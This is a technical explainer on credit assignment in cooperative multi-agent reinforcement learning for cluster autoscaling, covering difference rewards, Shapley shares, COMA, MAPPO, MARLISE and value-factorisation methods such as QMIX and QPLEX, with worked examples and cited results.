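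Making the local rewards add up to the team reward isn't enough. Wolpert and colleagues showed this with 168 simulated agents that each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors produced a total reward of $y e^{-y/6}$, which is highest when six agents attend. With so many agents, the best arrangement puts six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

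The local reward in this experiment was an equal share of the night's total. Six visitors on a quiet night produce 2.21 between them, or 0.37 each. An agent that leaves a crowded night to become the seventh visitor there gets 0.31 instead of almost nothing, but the quiet night's total falls to 2.18. Every agent in the crowd has the same incentive, so the quiet nights fill up. The newcomer's difference reward would be −0.03, which gives it no reason to move.

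In a typical run, the weekly total after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with local rewards, 6.01 with the team reward and 13.05 with difference rewards. Agents with the team reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards. When only one night counted, they took five times as long as agents with difference rewards.

### How a team reward hides one agent's effect

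The slow learning has a simple statistical cause. Suppose the team reward is the average of $N$ services' scores, and each score fluctuates independently with standard deviation σ. One agent's good decision raises its own service's score by δ. The average then rises by only $\delta/N$, while random fluctuations move it by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\delta/N}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

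For $N = 50$, this signal-to-noise ratio is 0.14 times the ratio for an agent on its own. An improvement of one standard deviation of the service's own score is only a seventh of a standard deviation of the team reward. Averaging reduces the noise only with the square root of the number of steps, so the agent needs 50 times as much experience to judge its action equally well. Using the sum of the scores instead of the average doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor.

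Assuming independence is optimistic for a cluster, because a traffic surge often hits many services at once. If all the scores rose and fell together, averaging wouldn't reduce the noise, and the ratio would fall as $1/N$, to 0.02 for 50 agents. But a critic that observes the traffic can predict a shared surge and subtract its effect, so only the variation it can't predict remains as noise.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) gives a formula for the variance of one agent's update in policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. The variance is roughly $\sigma_{\text{self}}^2 + (N-1)\sigma_{\text{others}}^2$, where the first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from everyone else's. Yang and Liu measured it in a one-step game in which agents assign demand to shared resources, and it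 grew slightly faster than linearly with the number of agents, from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

Better algorithms can't remove the problem completely. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng consider $n$ agents that each choose between a right and a wrong action, where the team reward is the share of agents that chose correctly. That reward has only $n+1$ possible values, so with 50 agents, each trial supplies at most 5.7 bits of information, while specifying every right action takes 50 bits. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from the team reward needs a number of trials that grows almost in proportion to $n$. If the algorithm also has the local rewards, and each agent directly affects only a few neighbours, a number of trials that grows with the logarithm of $n$ is enough.

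They also tried a problem similar to cluster management, in which computers fail at random and each failure makes neighbouring computers more likely to fail. Agents trained on local rewards improved much faster than agents trained on the team reward, but were not guaranteed to find the best joint policy. Local rewards are a reasonable choice when services hardly affect each other, but on a full node they can make agents quickly learn the wrong behaviour.

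### Credit when both agents act

The two-agent example shows what decomposition can add. When the replica agent adds a replica and the CPU agent raises the limit, the team reward is −6. Both agents receive that number, which doesn't tell either of them how much its own action mattered. Two ways of assigning credit give more specific answers:

| Signal | Replica agent | CPU agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
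| Difference reward against holding | −6 − 8 = −14 | −6 − 10 = −16 | −30 |
| Shapley share | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The difference reward measures how much an agent's action changed the result, given what the other agent did. If the replica agent had held, the CPU agent's action alone would have earned 8, so adding the replica lowered the team's reward by 14 points. The two difference rewards add up to −30, much more than the actual loss, because each agent's action was enough to spoil the other's.

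The Shapley value divides the −6 fairly between the agents. Each agent's share is the amount it would change the team reward if the agents acted one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If the replica agent goes first, it adds 10, and if it goes second, it changes the reward from 8 to −6, a loss of 14. Its share is (10 − 14)/2 = −2. The CPU agent adds 8 if it goes first and subtracts 16 if it goes second, so its share is −4.

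For any number of agents, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of all agents and $v(C)$ is the team reward when the agents in group $C$ act and the rest hold. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025), which builds a training method on this formula, lists its main properties. An agent that contributes nothing gets nothing, agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and the shares add up to the team's total. The paper also states that no group has reason to break away from this division, provided that the game is convex, which roughly means that agents add more when they join larger groups. The two-agent example is not convex, since the agents earn 10 and 8 alone but −6 together, and services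 that compete for one node will often be in the same position.

A fair share can be a poor training reward. Suppose acting together earned 4 instead of −6. The Shapley shares would then be 3 for the replica agent and 1 for the CPU agent. An agent that holds gets 0, so each does better by acting whatever the other does. Both therefore learn to act, and the team earns 4 when it could have earned 10. The difference rewards would be −4 for the replica agent and −6 for the CPU agent, which correctly penalise each for acting when the other also acts.

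A correct difference reward makes each agent's own effect clearer, but the agents still have to agree on who should act. They can get stuck at a team reward of 8, with only the CPU agent acting, as they can when trained on the team reward. Neither agent gains by changing its action alone, because the CPU agent's difference reward would drop from 8 to 0 if it held, and the replica agent's would drop from 0 to −14 if it acted.

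Difference rewards also take far less computation than exact Shapley shares. They require one alternative outcome per agent, while Shapley shares require the result for every possible group of agents. With 12 agents, that is 12 alternatives compared with $2^{12}$ = 4,096 groups. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), on teams of language models, removes one agent at a time partly to reduce this computation.

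*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that reducing noise in the reward signal helps more in larger teams. For one agent role, a removal-based signal had 41% as much noise as the shared reward with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine. With three agents, a less noisy hybrid signal did not improve training. With nine, agents trained on a removal-based signal beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. An operator with two or three scaling agents may therefore gain little from decomposing the reward.

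### Why a live cluster cannot supply the counterfactual

Difference rewards and Shapley shares both depend on outcomes that didn't happen. When both agents respond to a surge, the operator observes only the −6. To observe the 8, the operator would have to send the same requests to the same node, with the same queues and cached data, while the replica agent held. By the time the reward is known, the surge has passed and the new replica has changed the node's state.

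If the team reward includes a charge for reserved cores, it is still easy to calculate how much lower that charge would have been without the extra replica. The response time without the replica is unknown, because it depends on how requests would have queued.

Comparing the surge with similar past ones is a poor substitute for rerunning it without one agent's action. Two similar surges in a cluster also differ by chance, and that difference can easily exceed the effect of one replica. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a simulator where eight agents fight a spreading fire. The simulator can restore any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and run it again without one agent's action. When the two runs had independent random events, the variance of the measured credit was 934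 times larger than when they shared the same events. Nearly 47% of the measurements were negative, although fighting the fire could never make it worse under the simulator's rules.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that for some teams of language models, the text written so far is the entire state, so a computer can restore it exactly and continue with a different action. A cluster can't be restored this way from a saved log of processor use and response times, because the log captures only a small part of the cluster's state.

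The usual solution is to use a simulator. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives a procedure that reuses the recorded history until the alternative run diverges from it, then draws new states and rewards from a simulator. The procedure assigns credit to moments in time, but difference rewards for agents could use the same approach. KARMA's simulated cluster already combines recorded and predicted transitions in a similar way. However, credit is the difference between two predictions, so a simulator that is a few per cent wrong about total response time may be useless for measuring one agent's effect if that effect is also a few per cent.

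### COMA and learned counterfactuals

Another approach is to have a neural network estimate the missing outcomes. The best-known method is COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. During training, a central critic estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of the whole joint action. Agent $i$'s advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid o_i)\, Q(s,(b,a_{-i}))$$

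The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the average return over all the actions $b$ that agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by its policy's probability of each, with the other agents' actions unchanged. This baseline removes the need to choose a default action. If each agent in the two-agent example acts half the time, the replica agent's baseline when the CPU agent acts is (−6 + 8)/2 = 1, and its advantage for acting is −6 − 1 = −7. The CPU agent's advantage for acting when the replica agent acts is −6 − 2 = −8.

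The critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs a value for each action one agent could take. With 12 services and three actions each, it needs three outputs at a time instead of 531,441. Foerster and colleagues also prove that the baseline does not change the expected policy update, so it can reduce noise without changing what the agents are trained to do.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent per unit and 35 training runs for each scenario. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of the battles in the four scenarios. That was 4 to 10 percentage points more than a central critic with an ordinary baseline, and 18 to 31 points more than the better of two versions with independent critics.

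Those win rates show that COMA could train good agents, but not whether its credit was accurate. Moghaddasi tested this directly in the wildfire simulator, with eight training runs for each type of reward. All the agents learned with MAPPO, as KARMA's do. The average burning time across the map (lower is better) was 26.6% with the shared team reward, 24.7% with a local reward for fighting nearby fire, and 20.9% with difference rewards from replay. With credit from a COMA-style critic it was 27.0%, no better than with the team reward.

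Four of the eight policies trained with the learned credit had stopped changing because their outputs had gone beyond a fixed limit. Removing the limit didn't help. The learned credit then scored 27.3%, against 26.6% for the team reward (lower is better). Difference rewards kept their advantage when Moghaddasi changed two rules of the simulation, scoring 11.3% against 21.2% for the team reward and 17.5% for the local reward.

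Moghaddasi then compared four of the critics' estimates with replays of every possible action. The critics' predictions explained over 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though these do different jobs.

This can happen because a critic learns only from the results of actions that agents took. It estimates the results of other actions from what it learned in other situations, and an error that hardly affects the predicted total can be larger than one agent's contribution. Scaling agents can have the same problem. If the two agents in the example nearly always act together, their critic is trained often on −6 and rarely on 8 or 10, the values it needs for assigning credit.

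The experiment supports using difference rewards wherever a good simulator exists, but the counterfactual for a scaling action has to run for at least as long as a replica takes to start. Moghaddasi's training reward measured outcomes only one step ahead. A new replica adds cost immediately but serves no requests until it has started, so a one-step comparison would include the cost and miss the benefit.

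Scaling also involves at least two objectives, speed and cost. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends COMA to give each agent a separate credit value for each objective. An agent that adds a replica might then get +3 for response time and −1 for cost. The separate values show whether an agent did badly because it was slow or because it was wasteful, though they are still estimates from a learned critic.

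### Using a model of a well-run system

Yang and Liu avoid the counterfactual altogether. Engineers often have a mathematical model of what a well-run system looks like, such as a queueing model that gives the best load for each server. The model doesn't specify what any agent should do, but it does make it possible to check whether an agent's action moved the system in the right direction. Their method changes each agent's advantage to

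$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}_i - \alpha\,\langle x - \tilde{x},\, z_i\rangle$$

Here $x$ lists the servers' loads after the action, $\tilde{x}$ lists the model's recommended loads, and $z_i$ measures how agent $i$'s action changes each load. The angle brackets denote a dot product. If an agent sends a job to a server at 80% load whose recommended load is 60%, the second term lowers the agent's advantage. Other agents' choices on other servers don't affect that term, so its noise stays about the same however many agents there are.

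Yang and Liu tested this on cloud scheduling, where agents send incoming jobs to servers and the team reward penalises delay and wasted energy. Scheduling differs from scaling, but the agents share capacity in much the same way. With two agents, their method did about as well as MAPPO and independently trained PPO agents. With ten, its reward was −9.69, against −29.40 for MAPPO and −28.71 for independent PPO, even though the other two had trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. The queueing model also gave Yang and Liu's agents information that the others lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

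Yang and Liu's agents kept learning well with up to 1,500 servers, but they gained little over a good fixed rule. Best-Fit, a central rule that assigns each job using the state of every server, did slightly better than the agents with up to 100 servers. With 1,500, the agents did slightly better, scoring −10.41 against the rule's −10.66. For large systems, Yang and Liu gave the term from the engineers' model 90% of the weight, so that model provided most of the guidance. The practical advantage is that the trained agents no longer need the model or a central dispatcher.

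### MARLISE: a mixed reward on a real cluster

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based In-place Scaling Engine for Edge-cloud Systems* (Prodanov, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) describes MARLISE, which gives each agent a mixed reward and runs on real hardware. Each microservice has its own agent, which adjusts the processor allocation once a second without restarting the service. A discrete version uses Q-learning with a neural network to raise, lower or keep the allocation. A continuous version uses PPO and can change the allocation by any amount within a range.

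Each agent observes its service's resource limit, usage, utilisation and priority, the free capacity in the system, and the average utilisation and priority of the other services. It also keeps a short history of these values. The local part of the reward, $\rho_i$, depends on utilisation $\eta_i$. Between a lower threshold of 30% and an upper threshold of 60%, it is

$$\rho_i = 1 + \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_U - \eta_L}$$

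which rises from 2 to 3 across the range. Above 60% it is 0. Below 30% it lies between −1 and 1, and is positive only if utilisation is rising. The shared part depends on every service's response time $\sigma_j$ in seconds, weighted by its priority $p_j$:

$$r_s = 1 - 5\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} (1+p_j)\,\sigma_j - 0.01\right)$$

Agent $i$ receives $0.5\rho_i + r_s$, where $\rho_i$ depends on its own utilisation and $r_s$ is a shared term that depends on response times. The utilisation term discourages hoarding, since an agent with far more capacity than it needs falls below the target range of 30–60%. But it can also reward an agent for taking capacity that others need. An agent just above 60% utilisation gains 1.5 points by taking enough capacity to get back into the range. Its total reward would still rise if that slowed a priority-0 neighbour by up to 0.3 seconds, which is longer than the 250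 milliseconds that Prodanov and colleagues allow for a whole response.

They tested MARLISE on two Raspberry Pi 5 computers as worker nodes, running three copies of a service that locates devices from Bluetooth signals. The cluster received 100 requests a second, and the split between the three services changed sharply every seven seconds. The third service's share went from 66.5% to 3% and then to 46%. For comparison, a heuristic adjusted allocations every second using fixed thresholds. The results are averages over 20 repetitions with previously trained agents. This table gives the percentage of responses that took longer than 250 milliseconds:

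| Service | Heuristic | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.43% | 7.14% | 8.67% |
| 2 | 19.60% | 21.12% | 19.26% |
| 3 | 25.99% | 24.53% | 12.05% |

Continuous actions more than halved the third service's violations and cut its average response time from 0.28 to 0.14 seconds. The second service hardly benefited, and the discrete version made it slightly worse. Both versions changed allocations more than the heuristic did.

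In a second experiment, Prodanov and colleagues gave the services different priorities. Each service took a turn at low, medium and high priority, so its violations should fall from left to right within each group of three:

| Service | Heuristic | Discrete: low / medium / high | Continuous: low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.43% | 8.45 / 7.47 / 7.10% | 12.18 / 9.53 / 8.17% |
| 2 | 19.60% | 19.56 / 20.11 / 19.63% | 20.87 / 20.29 / 17.89% |
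| 3 | 25.99% | 18.66 / 24.63 / 23.46% | 30.50 / 21.06 / 16.81% |

The continuous version follows the priorities for all three services, but the discrete version follows them only for the first, and the third service did best when its priority was low. Prodanov and colleagues conclude that both versions follow the priorities, which seems to overstate the discrete version's results.

Setting priorities also made some results worse. With the third service at low priority, the continuous version's average violation rate across the three services was 19.7%, compared with 18.7% for the heuristic. When the second service had high priority, its violations fell, but its average response time rose from 0.22 seconds under the heuristic to 0.29. The reward includes response times but has no term for violations, so the most important service got worse on the quantity the agents were trained to reduce.

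The last experiment added services while the cluster was running. It started with two, added a third after 15 seconds and a fourth after 30, and removed the first after 45. Nearly all the violations fell on the newest service:

| Change | Service affected | Heuristic | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third service joins | 3 | 23.40% | 17.03% | 22.21% |
| Fourth service joins | 4 | 81.90% | 45.99% | 81.86% |
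| First service leaves | 4 | 18.67% | 0% | 11.11% |

When the fourth service joined, the other three had already taken the capacity. Its average response time was 1.69 seconds under the fixed-threshold heuristic, 0.71 with discrete actions and 1.42 with continuous ones. The other three services responded in 0.02 seconds with practically no violations, so they could probably have given up some capacity. The continuous version had done best in the first experiment, but in this one it was only slightly better than the heuristic.

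The reward did not encourage this apparent hoarding. Even at priority 0, a response time of 1.42 seconds takes about 7 points off every agent's reward, far more than the 1.5 that an agent can earn from its own utilisation. A more likely explanation is that the agents don't observe response times, so they struggle to recognise when they should behave differently. They can detect the newcomer's trouble only through the average utilisation of the other services, where two services that aren't under strain partly hide it.

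Prodanov and colleagues compared their agents only with the heuristic. They did not test a single network trained to control all the services, although one could easily have set three or four processor allocations on two small computers. They also didn't train agents on only the local part of the reward or only the shared part. The improvement for the third service could therefore come from learning in general, from having one agent per service, or from the mixed reward.

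## Centralised training and value factorisation

COMA's critic takes every agent's action as input, but a scaling agent has to act before that information is available. Only training uses the critic, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that agents have while learning but not when they run.

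### What a central critic does

With a basic central critic, each step of training goes like this:

1. Each agent chooses an action from its own observations, and the cluster, usually a simulated one, moves to its next state.
2. The training program collects all the observations and the team reward, along with anything else it can measure, such as the free capacity on each node.
3. The critic estimates the team's return before and after the step. With $x$ standing for everything the critic receives, the program computes $\delta = r + \gamma V(x') - V(x)$.
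4. The program moves the critic's estimate $V(x)$ towards $r + \gamma V(x')$. It makes each agent's action more probable if δ is positive and less probable if δ is negative.

When training ends, the operator discards the critic and keeps only the policies, which no longer need the system-wide measurements.

Suppose another customer's job slows a node half the time, and the CPU agent can't observe this. The team's reward is usually 8 when the node is quiet and 2 when it is busy. A critic limited to that agent's observations predicts 5 every time, so an ordinary action gets an advantage of +3 or −3 depending on the other job. A central critic that receives the node's load predicts 8 or 2, so the same action gets an advantage of about 0. The local critic's errors cancel out over many steps, so the main benefit of the central critic is less noisy advantage estimates.

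A central critic can't make up for what an agent doesn't observe at run time. If the CPU agent has no measurement of free capacity, it can't learn to hold only when the node is full, so it learns only what works best on average.

Amato also warns against giving the critic only the true state of the system. Agents may act on their past observations, so the same state can lead to different results depending on what they observed earlier. The critic needs those observation histories to tell such cases apart.

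On its own, a central critic doesn't separate the agents' contributions. If both agents in the two-agent example act half the time, the critic's estimate is the average payoff, 3. When both act, the team earns −6 and each agent gets an advantage of −9. When only the replica agent acts, the team earns 10 and each agent gets +7, which also reinforces the CPU agent's decision to hold. COMA's baseline was meant to give each agent a more specific signal.

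### MADDPG, MAPPO and independent PPO

MADDPG, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, was designed for continuous actions such as processor limits. Each agent has a deterministic policy $\mu_i$ and its own central critic $Q_i$, which takes in everyone's observations and actions. The critic learns to predict

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

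where the primes on $Q_i'$ and on the actions mark slowly updated copies of the critic and policies. The policy's parameters $\theta_i$ then follow the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\ \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big]$$

The second factor is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to agent $i$'s action. If the critic estimates that another tenth of a core would raise the return, given the other agents' actions, the policy shifts towards a higher limit for that observation.

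Each agent in MADDPG has its own critic, so the agents' rewards can differ, as they would for tenants of a public cloud. But the training target requires the other agents' policies, which competing tenants wouldn't share. Lowe and colleagues suggest learning approximations of those policies from the agents' actions. MADDPG is now mainly of historical interest. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better.

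MAPPO, the method that trained KARMA's agents, applies PPO's clipped update to each agent's policy, using a central critic. Independent PPO applies the same update with the same team reward but a local critic, so the two methods differ only in the advantage:

| Method | Simplest form of the advantage |
|---|---|
| MAPPO | $\hat{A} = r + \gamma V(x') - V(x)$, with system-wide information $x$ |
| Independent PPO | $\hat{A}_i = r + \gamma V(o_i') - V(o_i)$, with agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ |

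One would expect MAPPO to win easily, but the early evidence was contradictory. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that independent PPO did much better on hard maps in the game StarCraft II. A few months later, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found almost no difference on the same maps. These are the median percentages of battles won:

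| Map | Independent PPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | Independent PPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Six units against eight | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| Eight units against nine | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

The critic's input is probably part of the explanation. Yu and colleagues found that joining all the agents' observations into one long input worked badly, especially with many agents. The game's own summary of the global state worked better, but it left out details such as which actions an agent could take. The best critics received both the global state and the agent's own observation, preferably without duplicated measurements. A scaling agent's critic would similarly receive a summary of the cluster and the full measurements of the agent's own service.

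The central critic helped more in some of the larger teams. On a map with 27 units against 30, MAPPO won 93.8% of battles and independent PPO won 69.5%. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, Yu and colleagues gave the critic those cards as input. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.9 out of 25 and independent PPO averaged 24.0. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and independent PPO averaged 20.8. This suggests that a central critic is most useful when there are many agents and something important is hidden from them.

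Recent comparisons differ on which method performs best. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, MAPPO and independent PPO both did well in most scenarios, and independent PPO was ahead in three. In *VolleyBots* (2025), where drones play volleyball, MAPPO completed all three cooperative tasks, while MADDPG and the value-factorisation method QMIX failed. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) lists MAPPO and QPLEX, a successor to QMIX, among the most consistent methods across its cooperative tasks, and COMA among the weakest.

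None of these tests involved a computing cluster. They support MAPPO as a sensible default, but an operator has good reason to also train independent PPO, which needs no system-wide data. If independent PPO performs as well, the central critic isn't worth the added effort.

### Building the team's value from one estimate per agent

Value factorisation keeps a single team reward and a single prediction of the team's return, but builds that prediction from one learned estimate per agent. It is easy to confuse with reward decomposition, which gives each agent a separate reward, because both produce one number per agent.

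The agents' individual value estimates don't measure how much each agent contributed to the team's result. Each agent uses its estimates only to rank its actions. If the team's value is the sum of these estimates, adding 5 to all of the replica agent's and subtracting 5 from all of the CPU agent's would change neither the predicted team value nor either agent's choice.

Value factorisation is meant to make Q-learning practical for a team of agents. A Q-learning update needs the highest value in the next state. With 12 services and three actions each, finding it means searching 531,441 joint actions. If every agent can find its part of the best joint action by maximising its own estimate, the agents need to compare only 36 values in total. Researchers call this property individual-global-max (IGM).

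The simplest way to guarantee it is to add the estimates up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced VDN, which predicts the team's value by adding the agents' individual value estimates. If two agents' estimates are 3 and 2 and the training target is 8, the team's prediction of 5 is 3 too low, and the update raises both estimates. The paper found that VDN outperformed both a single central agent and agents that learned separately from the team reward.

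QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function of the estimates:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_N), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The condition makes the function monotonic, so raising an agent's estimate never lowers the team's. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, enforce it with a mixing network whose weights are never negative. Other networks generate those weights from the system's state, so the way the estimates combine can change with that state. Like a central critic, the mixing network is needed only during training.

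A monotonic mixture can represent more than a sum can. Suppose two services call each other, and expanding either one alone gives a reward of 1, expanding both gives 8, and expanding neither gives 0. QMIX can represent these rewards exactly. The closest sum gives 2.5 for either one alone, 6.5 for both and −1.5 for neither. Despite these errors, the agents still correctly choose to expand both services, because expanding is better for each agent whatever the other does.

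### Why both methods fail on the two-agent example

The two-agent example is harder. Suppose training samples all four joint actions equally often, and each method finds the values with the smallest squared error:

| Joint action | True payoff | Best sum (VDN) | Best monotonic mixture (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the replica agent acts | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Only the CPU agent acts | 8 | 2 | 6 |
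| Both act | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The best-fitting sum can be calculated from average payoffs. When the replica agent holds, the average payoff is (0 + 8)/2 = 4. When the CPU agent holds, it is (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The overall average is 3, so the estimate for both holding is 4 + 5 − 3 = 6. This is the highest of the four estimates, so both agents hold and the team earns 0.

The best monotonic mixture gives the first three outcomes their average, (0 + 10 + 8)/3 = 6. Despite this tie, the agents don't choose at random among the three, because each uses only its own estimates. When the CPU agent acts, the mixture must fall from 6 to −6 if the replica agent acts too. A monotonic mixture can fall this way only if the replica agent's own estimate is lower for acting than for holding. The same applies to the CPU agent, so both hold and the team again earns 0.

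More training data or a larger network wouldn't fix this. The replica agent should act if the CPU agent holds, since 10 is better than 0, but hold if the CPU agent acts, since 8 is better than −6. Each agent has only one ranking of its actions for a given observation, and no single ranking is right in both cases. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues point out that this happens whenever an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Services competing for the last free core on a node often face this problem.

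#### How sampling changes the fit

In practice, agents try some joint actions more often than others, because they mostly repeat what currently looks best and explore at random only some of the time. Frequent joint actions have more influence on the fit. Suppose the replica agent acts 90% of the time and the CPU agent holds 90% of the time. The highest estimated sum is then 9.76, when only the replica agent acts, and the other estimates are all below 2.2, so the agents keep choosing the best joint action.

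But the agents can also get stuck on the second-best option. If the replica agent holds 90% of the time and the CPU agent acts 90% of the time, the best-fitting sum gives an estimate of 7.76 when only the CPU agent acts. When only the replica agent acts, the estimate is −9.44, although the true payoff is 10. A monotonic mixture is little better, estimating −4.4 for the same case. The agents therefore continue to receive 8, and the estimates give them no reason to try the better option.

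When agents explore separately, as here, the best sum ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff against the other agent's current behaviour, which is the same ranking an agent learning independently would reach. VDN's central training therefore does not change the final choice in a one-step problem like this.

### Relative overgeneralisation

An action that works well only with a cooperative partner looks bad while the partner is still exploring. Agents may therefore settle on a safer but poorer joint action, a failure called relative overgeneralisation. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard example in which two agents have three actions each. They earn 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise.

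If the partner chooses at random, the first action earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3 on average, and either of the others earns −4. Each agent therefore learns to avoid the first action, and the team ends up with 0. The first action is better only if the partner takes it more than 37.5% of the time. Once both agents have abandoned it, an agent that tries it again will almost always get −12.

In scaling, this could happen when a front end and a database both need to grow. Adding only front-end replicas might overload the database, while adding only database replicas would increase cost without any benefit. If each agent tries adding replicas while the other is still exploring, both may learn to avoid adding them.

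The two-agent example shows a milder form of the problem. If both agents act half the time, each does better on average by holding. The replica agent averages 4 when it holds and 2 when it acts, and the CPU agent averages 5 and 1. This lasts only while both explore, because once one agent reliably holds, the other gains by acting.

A central critic doesn't remove the problem, because each policy still learns from averages over the other agent's behaviour. Suppose the critic is perfect and each agent's probability of acting changes in proportion to how much better acting is than holding. If both agents start at 0.5, they reach the best outcome, 10, because the CPU agent's probability falls faster. If the CPU agent starts at 0.6 and the replica agent at 0.4, they settle on a worse outcome, 8.

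One remedy is to make agents optimistic, so that they either ignore results that would lower an estimate or learn more slowly from those results. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues report in their review that ignoring such results provably finds the best joint action if there is only one and the environment has no randomness. A cluster's rewards vary with traffic, so a fully optimistic agent would overvalue any action it happened to try when traffic was light.

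Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO is also prone to relative overgeneralisation in principle, yet it did well in StarCraft. They suggest that a battle lasts long enough for agents to replace one difficult simultaneous decision with a series of easier ones. Scaling agents can sometimes do the same. If the CPU agent acts first and the replica agent observes the new limit before deciding, the replica agent can keep the replica count unchanged. Taking turns doesn't help when both agents have to respond to a surge at once.

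### Weighted QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX

Weighted QMIX gives good joint actions more influence on the fit. In the ideal version, the best joint action has a weight of 1 and all others a smaller weight α. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a small enough α always makes the mixture select the best joint action. In the two-agent example, α has to be below about 0.0135.

The guarantee has a gap, however. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found payoffs for which no α works. A small change to the two-agent example also produces such payoffs. If the agents earned 1 instead of 0 when both held, the best mixture would always assign that joint action a value at least as high as the one where only the replica agent acts, and each agent's own estimates would favour holding.

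A further problem for the practical version is that the best joint action isn't known in advance. It therefore trains a second, unrestricted network to estimate joint values, and gives full weight to the agents' current choice and to any joint action that seems better. With equal sampling and α at 0.01, if the mixture were refitted completely after each change, it would find the best joint action in the two-agent example only if it started there. Otherwise it would end up alternating between both agents holding and both acting.

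QTRAN also learns an unrestricted joint value, alongside a sum of the agents' individual estimates that is used to choose actions. With a correction term added, the sum must equal the joint value for the chosen joint action and be at least the joint value for every other. In the two-agent example, the replica agent could have estimates of 5 for acting and 4 for holding, and the CPU agent 4 for acting and 5 for holding. The sum is then 10 for the best joint action and 8 or 9 for the rest. The sum greatly overestimates two of the others, but the agents still choose correctly. In practice, QTRAN enforces its conditions only through penalties in the training loss. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues explain that this loss is hard to optimise and that QTRAN does poorly on complex tasks.

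QPLEX starts from the value of the agents' preferred joint action and subtracts a penalty for each agent that departs from it. The size of each penalty can depend on the whole joint action, a dependence QMIX lacks. In the two-agent example, QPLEX can reproduce the true payoffs exactly. The preferred joint action is worth 10. If the replica agent alone departs from it by holding, the penalty is 10, which leaves 0. If the CPU agent alone departs by acting, the penalty is 16, which leaves −6. If both depart, the penalties can total 2, which leaves 8.

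Training may not find the right answer even when the network can represent it. If QPLEX's agents currently choose the joint action in which only the CPU agent acts, the network can't give any other joint action a higher value. At best, it values both good outcomes at 9, so the agents don't switch. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if the agents still choose it after the network has refitted around that choice, and show that QPLEX can have several poor stable points.

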